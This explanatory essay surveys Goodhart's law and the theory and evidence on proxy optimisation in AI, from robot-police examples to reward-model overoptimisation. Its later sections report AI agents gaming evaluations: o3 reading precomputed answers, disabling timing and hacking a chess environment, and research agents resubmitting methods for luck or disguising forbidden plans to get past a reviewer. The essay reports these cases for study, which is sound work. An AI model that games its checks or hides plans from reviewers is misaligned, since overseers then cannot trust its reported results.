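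Manheim and Garrabrant describe three ways that acting on a system can weaken the link between a proxy and its goal. The robots could change the measure directly by deleting records. They could intervene at a step between the goal and the measure, as the chief does by discouraging reports. Or they could change something that affects both the goal and the measure, such as street lighting. This can be harmless or even good, since better lighting may well prevent crime. But once every street is well lit, differences in the count between districts depend more on other things, such as how willing people are to call the police, so the count becomes a worse guide to what the city should do next.

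In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim argues that caution helps less with causal mistakes than with luck or extreme scores. A developer can guard against the latter two by limiting how hard a system optimises and checking the results independently before going further. Limiting side effects is harder, because the system predicts them with the same faulty causal model that led it to the action. In his example, which alludes to a real campaign in China, a government kills birds because they eat crops, but overlooks that the birds also eat insects that destroy crops. He expects these mistakes to appear after deployment, since people who design tests usually allow only actions whose effects they understand. Manheim presents these conclusions as provisional. One reply in the discussion below his essay is that an AI could work out where its causal knowledge is thin and take extra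 care there.

### When somebody else is optimising

Adversarial Goodhart involves at least two parties with different goals. In one version, which Manheim and Garrabrant connect with Campbell's law, an agent knows what measure someone else will use and acts so that selecting on that measure serves the agent's own goals.

Suppose a company sells patrol software to the city in a cheap version and an expensive one. The company knows that the city renews a contract whenever recorded crime falls, so it places the expensive version in districts where crime has just jumped and will probably fall again on its own. The crime records are all accurate, but the city ends up renewing mostly the expensive contracts.

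In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the city's measure is again *M* = *G* + *X*, where *X* is luck. The company selects for a high value of its own profit multiplied by *X*. If luck averages zero, this product is uncorrelated with profit across all districts. But luck is mostly good among the districts with high scores, so the correlation is positive there. The company has used the noise in the city's measure to steer the city's choice systematically in its own favour, whereas in the patrol trials the noise only made the results disappointing.

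The other version is the cobra effect, named after a possibly untrue story about people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on them. The measurer creates the problem by offering a reward. The agent then raises the measure by a method nobody had reason to use before, as rat catchers did in Hanoi. Before the city rewarded a low count, call handlers picked up the phone at about the same speed every month, so waiting times had no visible effect on the count. Once the city rewards a low count, the robots have a reason to let the phone ring.

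### What honest records would prevent

Keeping the records accurate would stop the robots from deleting crimes from them, but not from imposing a curfew or keeping callers waiting. Luck would still affect the patrol trials, and the software company never needed to falsify a record.

Most of these failures also don't require an agent that understands the measurer. Regressional and extremal Goodhart need only selection, and causal Goodhart needs only an action with effects that somebody failed to foresee. Even a cobra effect can arise by trial and error, if training reinforces long waits because low counts followed them. The software company's plan, however, works only because the company knows what the city counts and how the city will react.

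*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) makes a related distinction based on what happens to the evaluation. In its "Goodhart regime", the evaluation stays fixed, and an agent shifts effort from things that aren't evaluated to things that are. Evaluators can respond by evaluating more things. In the "Campbell regime", the agent makes its own work harder to assess, which is a step towards deceiving an overseer. The paper presents its claims about the Campbell regime as conjectures.

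### Are there really four mechanisms?

Manheim and Garrabrant say that the four kinds of failure often occur together, and one symptom can fit several of them. For example, if length improves an AI model's answers up to a point and then stops helping, its overlong answers are an extremal failure. But if good answers were long only because they contained more information, length itself never improved them, and the failure is causal. A developer who saw only the long answers could not tell which it was.

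The adversarial category fits least well with the other three. Fronsdal objects that it describes who exploits a weakness, while the others describe the weakness itself. An adversary can exploit luck, extreme values or a causal link, as the software company did with luck. He therefore lists the mechanisms separately from how they arise, which is "naive" when a system honestly pursues the proxy and "adversarial" when it uses the proxy for a goal of its own. The objection seems right, and Manheim and Garrabrant partly concede it when they describe adversaries as working through the other mechanisms. Still, Fronsdal's distinction may be hard to apply, and he leaves open whether anyone can clearly tell the two cases apart.

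The list may not be complete, and Demski and Garrabrant write of "at least" four types. They are unsure where to put an AI that takes control of its own reward signal, or one that changes what people want to make them easier to satisfy. It might be extremal, causal or a fifth type. In *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, Mateusz proposes a scheme meant to cover every failure. Under this scheme, a person who optimises a proxy can be wrong about which things affect which, about the form of those effects, or about how chance enters. The scheme covers a great deal, but mainly because it defines every failure as a mistake about one of these three. It also doesn't fit the patrol trials well, because a city that understood the odds perfectly would still get a worse plan, on average, than it could have chosen with an exact measure.

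For someone building an AI system, it may matter more when each problem is likely to appear. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that as optimisation gets stronger, the problems appear in roughly this order: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. They give reasons for this order but no measurements. Extremal failures may give no sign while optimisation is weak, and an adversary has reason to behave well until testing is over. If they are right, a developer could correct for luck, find that the proxy now predicts real results very well, and still have learned little about how the proxy will behave in a much more capable system.

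## When does more optimisation do harm?

Optimising a proxy can leave people worse off than if the optimisation had stopped earlier, or than if it had never started. Suppose residents' true safety rises from 40 to 70 as the robots push the crime count down, then falls to 60 as they push it further. The city should have stopped at 70, but residents are still safer than they were at the start. Some of the theorems about when optimisation does harm establish only this milder kind.

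### Leaving liberty out of the measure

Suppose the value of life in the city is √safety + √liberty, where safety and liberty always sum to 10. Because of the square roots, each extra unit of either adds less value than the one before. The robots maximise safety and ignore liberty.

| Safety | Liberty | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The first three units that the robots shift from liberty to safety make residents better off. The next three undo that gain, and any further shift leaves residents worse off than before the robots came, even though the robots' reward keeps rising all the way to 10.

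This is a small version of the model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In the model, people care about several attributes of the world and want more of each. Resources are limited, so an AI eventually has to reduce one attribute to increase another. Each attribute has a lowest possible level, and the proxy leaves out at least one attribute. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the AI settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its lowest level. This is because if liberty, for example, were still above its minimum, the robots could remove a little more of it, spend the freed resources on safety and score higher, so they would not have settled yet.

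The missing attributes might matter very little, so that result alone does not show harm. A second theorem adds a condition called compactness. Roughly, it means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. If this holds, and some missing attribute can also fall low enough, then optimising the proxy pushes true value below any given level. Without compactness, this need not happen for at least one incomplete proxy. Diminishing returns, as in the city example, are a typical reason for trade-offs to become undesirable in this way.

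Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. A balanced site scores 5 on each, for a total of 20. If the proxy covers only two attributes and the others fall to zero, the site can reach about 7.1 on each of the two, for a total of 14.1. In their plots, total value first rises, then levels off and drops quickly, ending below its starting level whichever two attributes the designers choose.

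### A floor under the losses

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts the first theorem but argues that compactness is the wrong condition for harm. In one way it is too weak, because it can hold even when optimising the proxy leaves people better off. Something similar could happen in the city if it was so badly run that it began with 2 units of safety and 2 of liberty, and wasted the rest. The robots would still end at 10 and 0, but this would raise the city's value from 2.83 to 3.16. The residents would be better off because liberty cannot fall below zero. The theorem guarantees disaster only when this minimum is low enough, and in reality it may not be.

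Compactness is also too strong, because it excludes every case with a limit on how bad things can get. Value in the city cannot fall below zero, so the second theorem doesn't cover the city, even though it shows the kind of failure the theorem is about.

Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if, in all the best achievable states, some neglected feature is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then misses the best outcome. Actual Balance holds if some neglected feature is above its minimum today, and every achievable state that reduces it to the minimum is worse than today. In that case, maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than they started. The original city meets both conditions, since it starts at 4.24 and can reach at most 3.16 without liberty, but the badly run city meets only Minimal Balance.

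The robots leave either city 1.31 units of value below the best possible outcome. Compared with the starting point, the original city loses 1.08 units and the badly run one gains 0.33. Either city should be willing to give up as much as 1.31 units to find out what its residents really want and pursue that instead.

Arguing from Actual Balance is nearly circular. If losing all liberty would be worse than the present, and the robots will remove all liberty, it follows immediately that the robots will make things worse. But the condition is useful because people can check it without knowing everything they value. They need only name one thing that the measure omits and ask whether any gain elsewhere could make up for losing all of it. In the case of a robot police force, surely no gain could make up for losing all liberty.

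Neth also points out that these results concern the long run. They don't establish how fast an AI approaches the final state, so a force that improves slowly might do good for decades before it does any harm.

### How extreme the errors are

A proxy can also go wrong without omitting anything, by measuring the goal with error. When the city chose among patrol plans whose scores contained normally distributed luck, it gained each time it extended the search. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that whether a longer search helps depends on how often extreme errors occur.

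An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of a very large value falls more slowly than any exponential curve, and light-tailed otherwise. Adult heights are light-tailed, as nobody is ten times taller than average, while wealth is heavy-tailed, as some people are many thousands of times richer.

Suppose half of all patrol plans are useful, with a true benefit of 1, and half are useless, with a benefit of 0. Each plan's score is its benefit plus an error unrelated to that benefit. The city keeps only the plans that score above a threshold. The table shows the share of kept plans that are useful under three kinds of error: a normal error with a standard deviation of 1, an exponential error that exceeds *x* with probability *e*^(−*x*), and a power-law error that exceeds *x* with probability 1/*x*³ for any *x* above 1. Only the power-law error is heavy-tailed.

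| Threshold | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 89% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 66% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 58% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 73% | 51% |

A useful plan needs an error of 9 to score 10, and a useless plan needs an error of 10. If errors are normally distributed, an error above 10 is about 15,000 times rarer than one above 9, so nearly every plan that scores above 10 is useful. Under the power law, an error above 10 is only 1.4 times rarer. We can then infer from a very high score that the plan had a huge error, but almost nothing about whether the plan is any good.

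El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove two results for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. With exponential errors, stronger selection raises the average benefit until it levels off, after which further selection is useless. They call this weak Goodhart. With power-law errors, the average benefit rises, then falls back towards its original level. Among the top candidates, a higher score goes with a lower benefit, which they call strong Goodhart. If the goal also follows a power law, the outcome depends on whether the goal or the error has the heavier tail.

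El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest a rule of thumb for how selective it is safe to be. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, it may be counterproductive to select more narrowly than about the top half of candidates. Selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule does not apply to every kind of error. When they gave the goal a power-law distribution as well, harm began only at a selection of about one candidate in 4 million, rather than the one in 256 or so expected under the rule.

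Even the power-law column never drops below 50%. If the errors are independent of the goal, heavy tails can remove all the benefit of optimisation, but they cannot make selecting by score worse on average than choosing at random, because a better plan is always at least as likely to pass the threshold as a worse one.

### The penalty for straying

Developers who train a language model against a reward model usually subtract a penalty for straying from the original model. The hope is that the reward model will be accurate enough for answers like those it learned from. The usual penalty is a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another:

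*D* = Σ *P*(*x*) log(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*))

Here *Q*(*x*) is the probability that the original model gives answer *x*, and *P*(*x*) is the probability that the new one does.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty can fail if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. Suppose the reward model overrates some of the original model's answers, with errors that follow the power law above. The new model behaves like the original, except that it draws one answer in 100 from those overrated by more than 1,000. This raises the average reward by about 15, with a divergence of 0.15. If it instead draws one answer in 100,000 from those overrated by more than a million, the average reward again rises by about 15, but the divergence is only 0.0003. The new model can therefore reach an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no penalty, while nearly all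 its answers stay as they were.

The same trick doesn't work with exponential errors. Each version would raise the average reward by about 10 and have a divergence of about 10. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality is also light-tailed with no upper limit, then weakening the penalty improves the answers without limit.

The name "catastrophic Goodhart" overstates the result. In the worst case the theorem describes, the new model is no more useful than the original, which wastes the training but isn't a disaster. The theorem also proves only that such models exist. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase the reward and the divergence together, which could still produce good answers.

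They then tested two openly available reward models to see which kind of error each had. They scored 30,000 strings of random text and 16,000 answers from a chat model, and also searched for text with an unusually high score. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, but one for random text was ambiguous. Giving the best text they found 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.03, with a divergence of over 13. The errors in these two models were therefore probably light-tailed, though the search covered only a tiny part of all possible text and could easily have missed a rare extreme.

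### Errors that depend on the goal

If reward models have light-tailed errors, the theorem suggests that optimising against them should be safe. Yet Gao and colleagues found that true quality fell under heavy optimisation. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors are not independent of quality.

They use an invented case to show how much this matters. Suppose quality is normally distributed, and the reward model makes errors only on middling answers, those within one standard deviation of the average. These errors are light-tailed and average zero. Even so, almost every answer with an extremely high score will be a middling one with a large error, because exceptional answers are much rarer than such errors. No matter how strong the optimisation is, it will typically select a middling answer.

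Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out the effect of dependence between the goal and the error in two cases. In the first, both are normal and the goal varies more than the error. Selecting for a higher score then keeps improving the goal, whatever the correlation between goal and error. They call this benign Goodhart because the candidates keep getting better even as the score gradually stops distinguishing among the top ones. In the second case, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest where the goal is lowest. Selecting for high scores then drives the goal down to its lowest possible value, and a lighter tail makes the goal fall faster. For example, doubling the score threshold cuts the expected goal to a quarter with one tail setting and to an eighth with a lighter one.

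The robot police force's crime count could easily have errors of this second kind. It is most misleading where victims are too frightened to report crimes, which is also where the police treat people worst. A city that rewards the lowest counts may therefore favour police who intimidate people.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that optimising a proxy can do unlimited damage. In their worst case, the proxy's error has an average of zero and the same variance at every level of the goal, but extreme errors are more common where the goal's value is lower. As selection on the proxy gets stricter, the expected value of the goal falls towards minus infinity. An auditor who checked only the error's average and variance would find nothing wrong with the proxy.

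They also simulated a recommender system whose users gradually come to prefer whatever they have already watched. The measure was right about the users' original tastes but underestimated how much exposure changes them. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The best version scored 56,539 on the goal, while the version that scored highest on the measure scored only 986 on the goal. The simulation is too simple to be much of a guide to actual recommenders, but it shows how one wrong assumption about people can produce errors that are largest for the highest-scoring system.

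### Can a proxy be safe at every step?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if there are two policies where one scores higher on the proxy and the other scores higher on the true reward. If a proxy is unhackable, raising the proxy score can never lower the true reward.

Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen is unhackable. The robot may neglect the kitchen, but no set of rooms with a higher proxy score is worth less to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy can also be hackable if it ignores differences in importance. Counting rooms is unhackable if the attic, bedroom and kitchen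 are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points. But if the kitchen is worth 3, this proxy ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, even though they are worth only 2.5.

Even the safe proxy for the attic and bedroom fails once the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic half the time scores half a point on average under both the proxy and the owner's preferences. Always cleaning the kitchen scores nothing under the proxy but a full point under the owner's preferences. The proxy therefore ranks cleaning the attic half the time above always cleaning the kitchen, which is the reverse of the owner's ranking.

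Skalse and colleagues prove that if a system can choose any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. This is because the expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the system takes each action in each situation. If two such sums rank policies differently and neither is constant, a small change to some policy will raise one and lower the other. The result still holds when the system can choose only some policies, provided they include every small variation on one of them.

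If there are only finitely many policies, useful unhackable proxies exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result slightly by excluding a special case in which all the policies lie along a single line. It also extends the analysis to systems that plan with a model of how the world responds to their actions. Even with a perfect reward, such a system may prefer the worse of two plans because its predictions are wrong. As with proxies, this is unavoidable when the range of policies is large enough. Unlike with proxies, a finite set of policies does not guarantee that a useful and safe imperfect model exists.

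Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that these definitions are demanding. A proxy counts as hackable if it wrongly ranks any two policies, even two terrible ones that training would never produce. So "almost every proxy is hackable" does not mean that optimising almost any proxy does harm. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical definition. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Reward hacking occurs only if optimising the proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy.

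### Where the path bends

Karwowski and colleagues explain why optimisation often helps at first and then does harm. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often the system takes each action in each situation. The possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, like a cut gem. A reward corresponds to a direction, and the best policy for that reward is the point in the solid farthest in that direction.

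In an invented example with two dimensions, a police force has 10 units of capacity. A patrol takes two units and a visit to a victim takes one, and there are four victims to visit. The proxy is the number of patrols, while the true value is the number of patrols plus the number of visits. The force starts with four visits and no patrols, for a value of 4. It uses its spare capacity to add three patrols, which raises the value to 7. Its capacity is now full, so each further patrol replaces two visits. The force ends with five patrols and no visits, for a value of 5.

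This happens when the path of optimisation hits a face of the solid. As in Fronsdal's account, a proxy less than 90 degrees from the true reward helps while the path is inside the solid. At a face the path has to bend, and each bend may turn it away from the goal. Unlike the trade-off between safety and liberty, the example involves no diminishing returns, only a limit on what the force can do.

Whether more optimisation does harm depends on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, which is 45 degrees in this example. If a patrol were worth three visits, the angle would be about 18 degrees. The value would then rise from 13 at the bend to 15 at the end, so optimising the proxy fully would be the right choice.

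Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from this picture. Someone who knows that the angle is at most *θ* should stop once the proxy, scaled to length 1, rises by less than sin *θ* for each unit of distance the policy moves. In the example, the proxy rises by 1 per unit before the bend and by 0.45 after it. If *θ* is 45 degrees, the limit is 0.71 and the force stops at three patrols, but if *θ* is 18 degrees, the limit is about 0.31 and the force continues. The rule gives the right answer in both cases, though a force that assumed 45 degrees when the angle was actually 18 would stop too early and lose 2 points.

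Goodharting occurred in about a fifth of the experiments on small artificial worlds, and was milder when later rewards counted for less. The stopping rule prevented it every time, but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the kind of world, because it has to prevent Goodharting for every possible true reward within the permitted angle. If the assumed limit on the angle is too low, the rule is no longer guaranteed to work.

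### How much information a safe proxy needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) compare a highly capable AI with one that has learned nothing, under objectives that score outcomes rather than actions. An untrained robot that moves at random will probably just fall over, which is useless but harmless. A very capable robot that maximises an arbitrary objective may rearrange the world to suit that objective. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold set between these two outcomes.

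To stay above the threshold, a fixed objective must contain a certain amount of information about what people want. They prove that this amount is at least

*D* / *p*

where *p* is the highest chance that a capable AI could bring about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. *D* measures how far the required safety level exceeds what an arbitrary objective would achieve. The smaller *p* is, the more safe alternatives the objective has to identify, because most of them will turn out to be unattainable.

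The size of this bound depends entirely on the values assumed. If an arbitrary objective achieves 0.001 on a scale where safety requires 0.5, and *p* is one in a million, then *D* is about 4 bits and the bound is 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is smaller than many photo files. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger figures because an outcome in their model is a whole future history. They suggest that specifying one might take terabytes, and that a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of them. These figures are illustrative, and were neither measured nor derived from the theorem.

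The proof also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. An AI that learned one blackout was bad would be no better at judging a slightly different blackout. A second version of the theorem groups similar outcomes together, but what an AI learns about one group still doesn't help it judge another. People and reward models generalise much more than this, though imperfectly, so the theorem probably overstates how much developers would have to specify.

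Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information developers can provide, there is some proxy that an AI can optimise to a limited extent and do better than an uninformed policy. This requires only that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they turn out. If the AI optimises the proxy too little, it misses some of the benefit, but optimising it too much may lead to catastrophe.

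### From the theorems to real systems

All these results keep the proxy and the true goal fixed during optimisation. Most describe what happens in the limit, or what could happen for some pair of policies. None includes an overseer who notices the damage and steps in, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people who keep revising the proxy can do better.

Some of the assumptions may exaggerate the danger. Real training stops, and never explores every possible policy. Kwa and colleagues point out that a reward model that scores texts of limited length cannot strictly have heavy-tailed errors, because there are only finitely many such texts and so their errors have a maximum. That maximum could still be large enough to cause trouble. Developers can also replace a reward that has stopped working, and often do.

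Other assumptions make optimisation look safer than it may be. The reassuring results for light-tailed errors mostly require the errors to be independent of the true value, which is probably false for reward models and would certainly be false for a police force that frightens people out of reporting crimes. The stopping rule requires a trustworthy limit on the angle between the proxy and the goal. To estimate that limit, or to check whether the errors are independent, developers need to know the true value of at least some of the highest-scoring behaviour. They can ask experts to judge a system that writes short answers, but for one that runs a city's police, they might need years of independent evidence about how people there live.

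## Does AI make the problem worse?

Hospitals and police forces gamed their measures without AI. AI makes the problem worse if it optimises proxies harder than people do, or if its ability to raise them improves faster than anyone's ability to judge the results.

### Wider search and cheaper cheating

*What failure looks like* uses a voter called Bob to illustrate the difference between raising a measure and serving a goal. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, or build a model of Bob and use it to find what would persuade him. Helping Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote is harder to improve by trial and error, because no quick measurement shows whether an attempt succeeded. Christiano expects machine learning to improve persuasion faster than this kind of help, because it lets people try a huge number of strategies.

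A wider search does no harm by itself. When the random errors in the patrol plans' scores followed a normal distribution, the city gained every time it tried more plans. A wider search becomes dangerous when extreme errors are common, or when the score is most misleading where people are worst off.

AI may also make cheating easier. In Hennessy and Goodhart's model, people inflate a figure more when faking it takes less effort. An officer who wants to turn a robbery into a lost wallet has to write a believable report and stick to the story. If software cuts that effort to a tenth, the model predicts ten times as much inflation for the same reward.

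AI can also optimise a score at a pace that people struggle to follow. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes nine AI agents that worked in parallel on a research problem with a numerical score, where 1 meant matching a model trained on correct labels. They reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. Each automated run at the organisation Arcadia Impact produced a couple of hundred batches of changes, full of jargon. According to *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, researchers who looked through the logs often came away with wrong or biased impressions.

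An AI system used at scale can change what it measures, as when a popular recommender alters its users' tastes. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, expect such effects to grow as AI systems become more influential. They also argue that every trained model departs somewhat from its developers' intentions, and that nobody can tell in advance how much optimisation will turn this into a serious failure. They conclude that developers need to limit how far they optimise general-purpose AI. They are right that models depart from their developers' intentions, since training uses limited data, limited computing power and an imperfect objective. Their claim that severe failure is plausibly the default is weaker, because the theorems about Goodhart's law show that some errors lead to disaster and others only to wasted effort, and nobody has established which kind real systems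 have.

Shame, fatigue or fear of prison may also hold back people who cheat, whereas an AI system doesn't tire and has only the restraints that its training and operators provide.

### A score that rises and then falls

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, where quality rose and then fell under optimisation, a large "gold" reward model replaced human raters, whose judgements would have cost too much. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimised against the proxies using reinforcement learning and "best-of-*n*", in which a model writes *n* answers and the one the proxy scores highest is kept.

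Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. The gold score, starting from zero, closely followed

*d*(*α* − *βd*) for best-of-*n*, and

*d*(*α* − *β* log *d*) for reinforcement learning.

Here *α* reflects how much the proxy helps at first, and *β* how quickly its errors outweigh that help. In best-of-*n* the divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so the effect of a wider search is easy to calculate. The table uses invented values, *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25.

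| Answers tried | Distance *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 0.38 |
| 24,000,000 | 4.00 | 0 |

The gain peaks when the search covers 147 answers and falls to zero at 24 million. Whatever the values of *α* and *β*, the best-of-*n* formula gives zero gain at twice the distance at which the gain peaks. The formula for reinforcement learning gives zero gain at about 2.7 times its peak distance, if the curve keeps its shape that far.

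Larger reward models and more training data delayed the fall in the gold score. Optimising a larger language model did not make the fall start earlier, as the score peaked at about the same distance as for a smaller model. The larger model gained less from optimisation, probably because it was better to begin with. These experiments therefore support the claim that more optimisation pressure does harm, but not the claim that it takes less pressure to do harm when the model is more capable.

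Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found that more capable agents often scored higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward. They gave flawed rewards to agents in four simulated settings, including road traffic and the response to an epidemic, and varied the agents' size, training time and ability to perceive and act. In one simulation, an AI controlled some of the cars near a motorway entrance. The true goal was short journeys, and the proxy was the average speed of the traffic. Small networks learned to merge into the traffic. Networks above a certain size learned to stop a car on the slip road, which held up everyone behind it and let the cars already on the motorway go fast.

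Pan and colleagues called such sudden changes phase transitions. They matter for safety because a developer who tested only the smaller networks would have seen nothing like the blocked slip road. But the agents' only information about what a traffic planner would want came from the flawed reward. A modern language model, by contrast, is trained on a great deal of text about traffic and planners before developers train it with rewards.

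Many developers now skip the separate reward model and train directly on people's choices between answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) found the same rise and fall in quality with these newer methods. Under heavy optimisation, quality often declined before training had gone through the data once.

### What a computer can check

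Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every attempt. A computer can run a test or check a proof for almost nothing, but human judgement is expensive. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports paying experienced researchers $150 an hour. At that rate, a ten-minute judgement costs $25, and a million of them cost $25 million. We would therefore expect AI to improve faster at goals that a computer can check, and the results of 2026 mostly fit that expectation.

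Mathematics is the clearest case. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) mentions a proof by Anthropic's model Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A confident tone might sway a human rater, but it has no effect on Lean. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, though that is much less work than checking the proof.

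AI has made similar progress on physics calculations with a definite answer. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, discusses a test of 50 unpublished research problems that might each take a world expert a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 98% of them correctly, for less than $3 per problem. Chandra and colleagues, who created the test, first marked several answers wrong but then found that the errors were in the human solutions.

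Chen and colleagues tried the same approach on the faults of AI models themselves. They chose ten failures for which public tests exist, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, trying them on a small open model and reading the scores. On each test, the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved was

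(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before).

The best method for deception closed 82% of the gap, equivalent to a model going from 0.50 to 0.91. The best results for sycophancy and reward hacking were 26% and 96%, respectively. The overall score was a geometric mean across several tests, which is zero if any test shows no improvement, so an agent could not succeed by exploiting a single weak test. The gains carried over to larger models and to a further test that the agents never saw.

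These methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers, though the comparison favours the agents. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea and no chance to test and revise it. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so the optimizer's curse inflates it, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

Some agents cheated, and a monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 of those cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, an agent built training data that copied the format of a test, and in eight, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer (some cases fell into more than one category). None of the 39 became a reported result.

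### What only people can judge

Chen and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend to research that nobody can score automatically. In August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton, also at Anthropic, tested a skill of that kind. *TASTE* asks whether AI models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer.

Ten researchers scored proposals written by an AI, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored them at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers would agree with these verdicts 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%. Random guessing over 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even Fable 5's result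 is hard to distinguish from guessing.

Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's estimate by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even though they and the researchers had been told not to focus on this. With the question removed, the models' accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. The models seem to have used responsiveness to the question as a proxy for the value of a research project, which is harder to assess.

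Longer reasoning reliably helped only Fable 5, whose accuracy rose from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort. It was the only model to improve both when comparing two proposals and when scoring one at a time. At maximum effort, every other model still scored within the range expected from guessing.

However, the test is small, and its answers are the researchers' opinions. Before discussion, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, regardless of how confident they were. A reader of the LessWrong post on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that neither they nor the models had enough time or resources to form a considered view. Nobody carried out the projects, so a model that disagreed with the researchers might sometimes have been right.

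*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested similar skills, with a contrasting result. It measured how well models design experiments and interpret the results when each research problem has a score. On eight tasks, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human expert while using 2.3 times less computing for its experiments, though the margin of error runs from 1.15 to 4.37. So models can show good research judgement, at least where they can try something and see a score, but they get no such score when choosing which problem is worth working on.

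Ordinary work lies somewhere in between. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that rank highest on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

This gap supports the argument about proxies more directly than speed does. If AI raises scores quickly but is poor at judging whether they still mean anything, people will have to do more and more of the judging. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that automated safety researchers could convince people that a dangerous system is safe without intending to deceive them, because errors in work that is hard to supervise can go unnoticed. The gap could also close, since developers want better judgement as well as better scores and can use experts'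 preferences as training data, though those preferences would then become the next proxy.

### How often do models cheat?

In 2025 the evaluation organisation METR published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. OpenAI's o3 cheated in 30.4% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but in only 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broader set of mostly software tasks. METR thought this was probably because models could see the scoring code in RE-Bench. In one task, which asked for a faster program, o3 found the answer that the scoring system had already calculated and returned that instead. It also disabled part of the timing. When METR asked o3 ten times whether such behaviour matched the user's intentions, its answer was no every time.

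The same model hacked far more often at chess. Palisade Research told models to win against a chess engine they could not beat. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that o3 hacked the game's environment in 88% of runs, while the earlier o1-preview tried to in 36%. o3's rates of 0.7%, 30.4% and 88% show that how often a model hacks depends on the task as well as the model.

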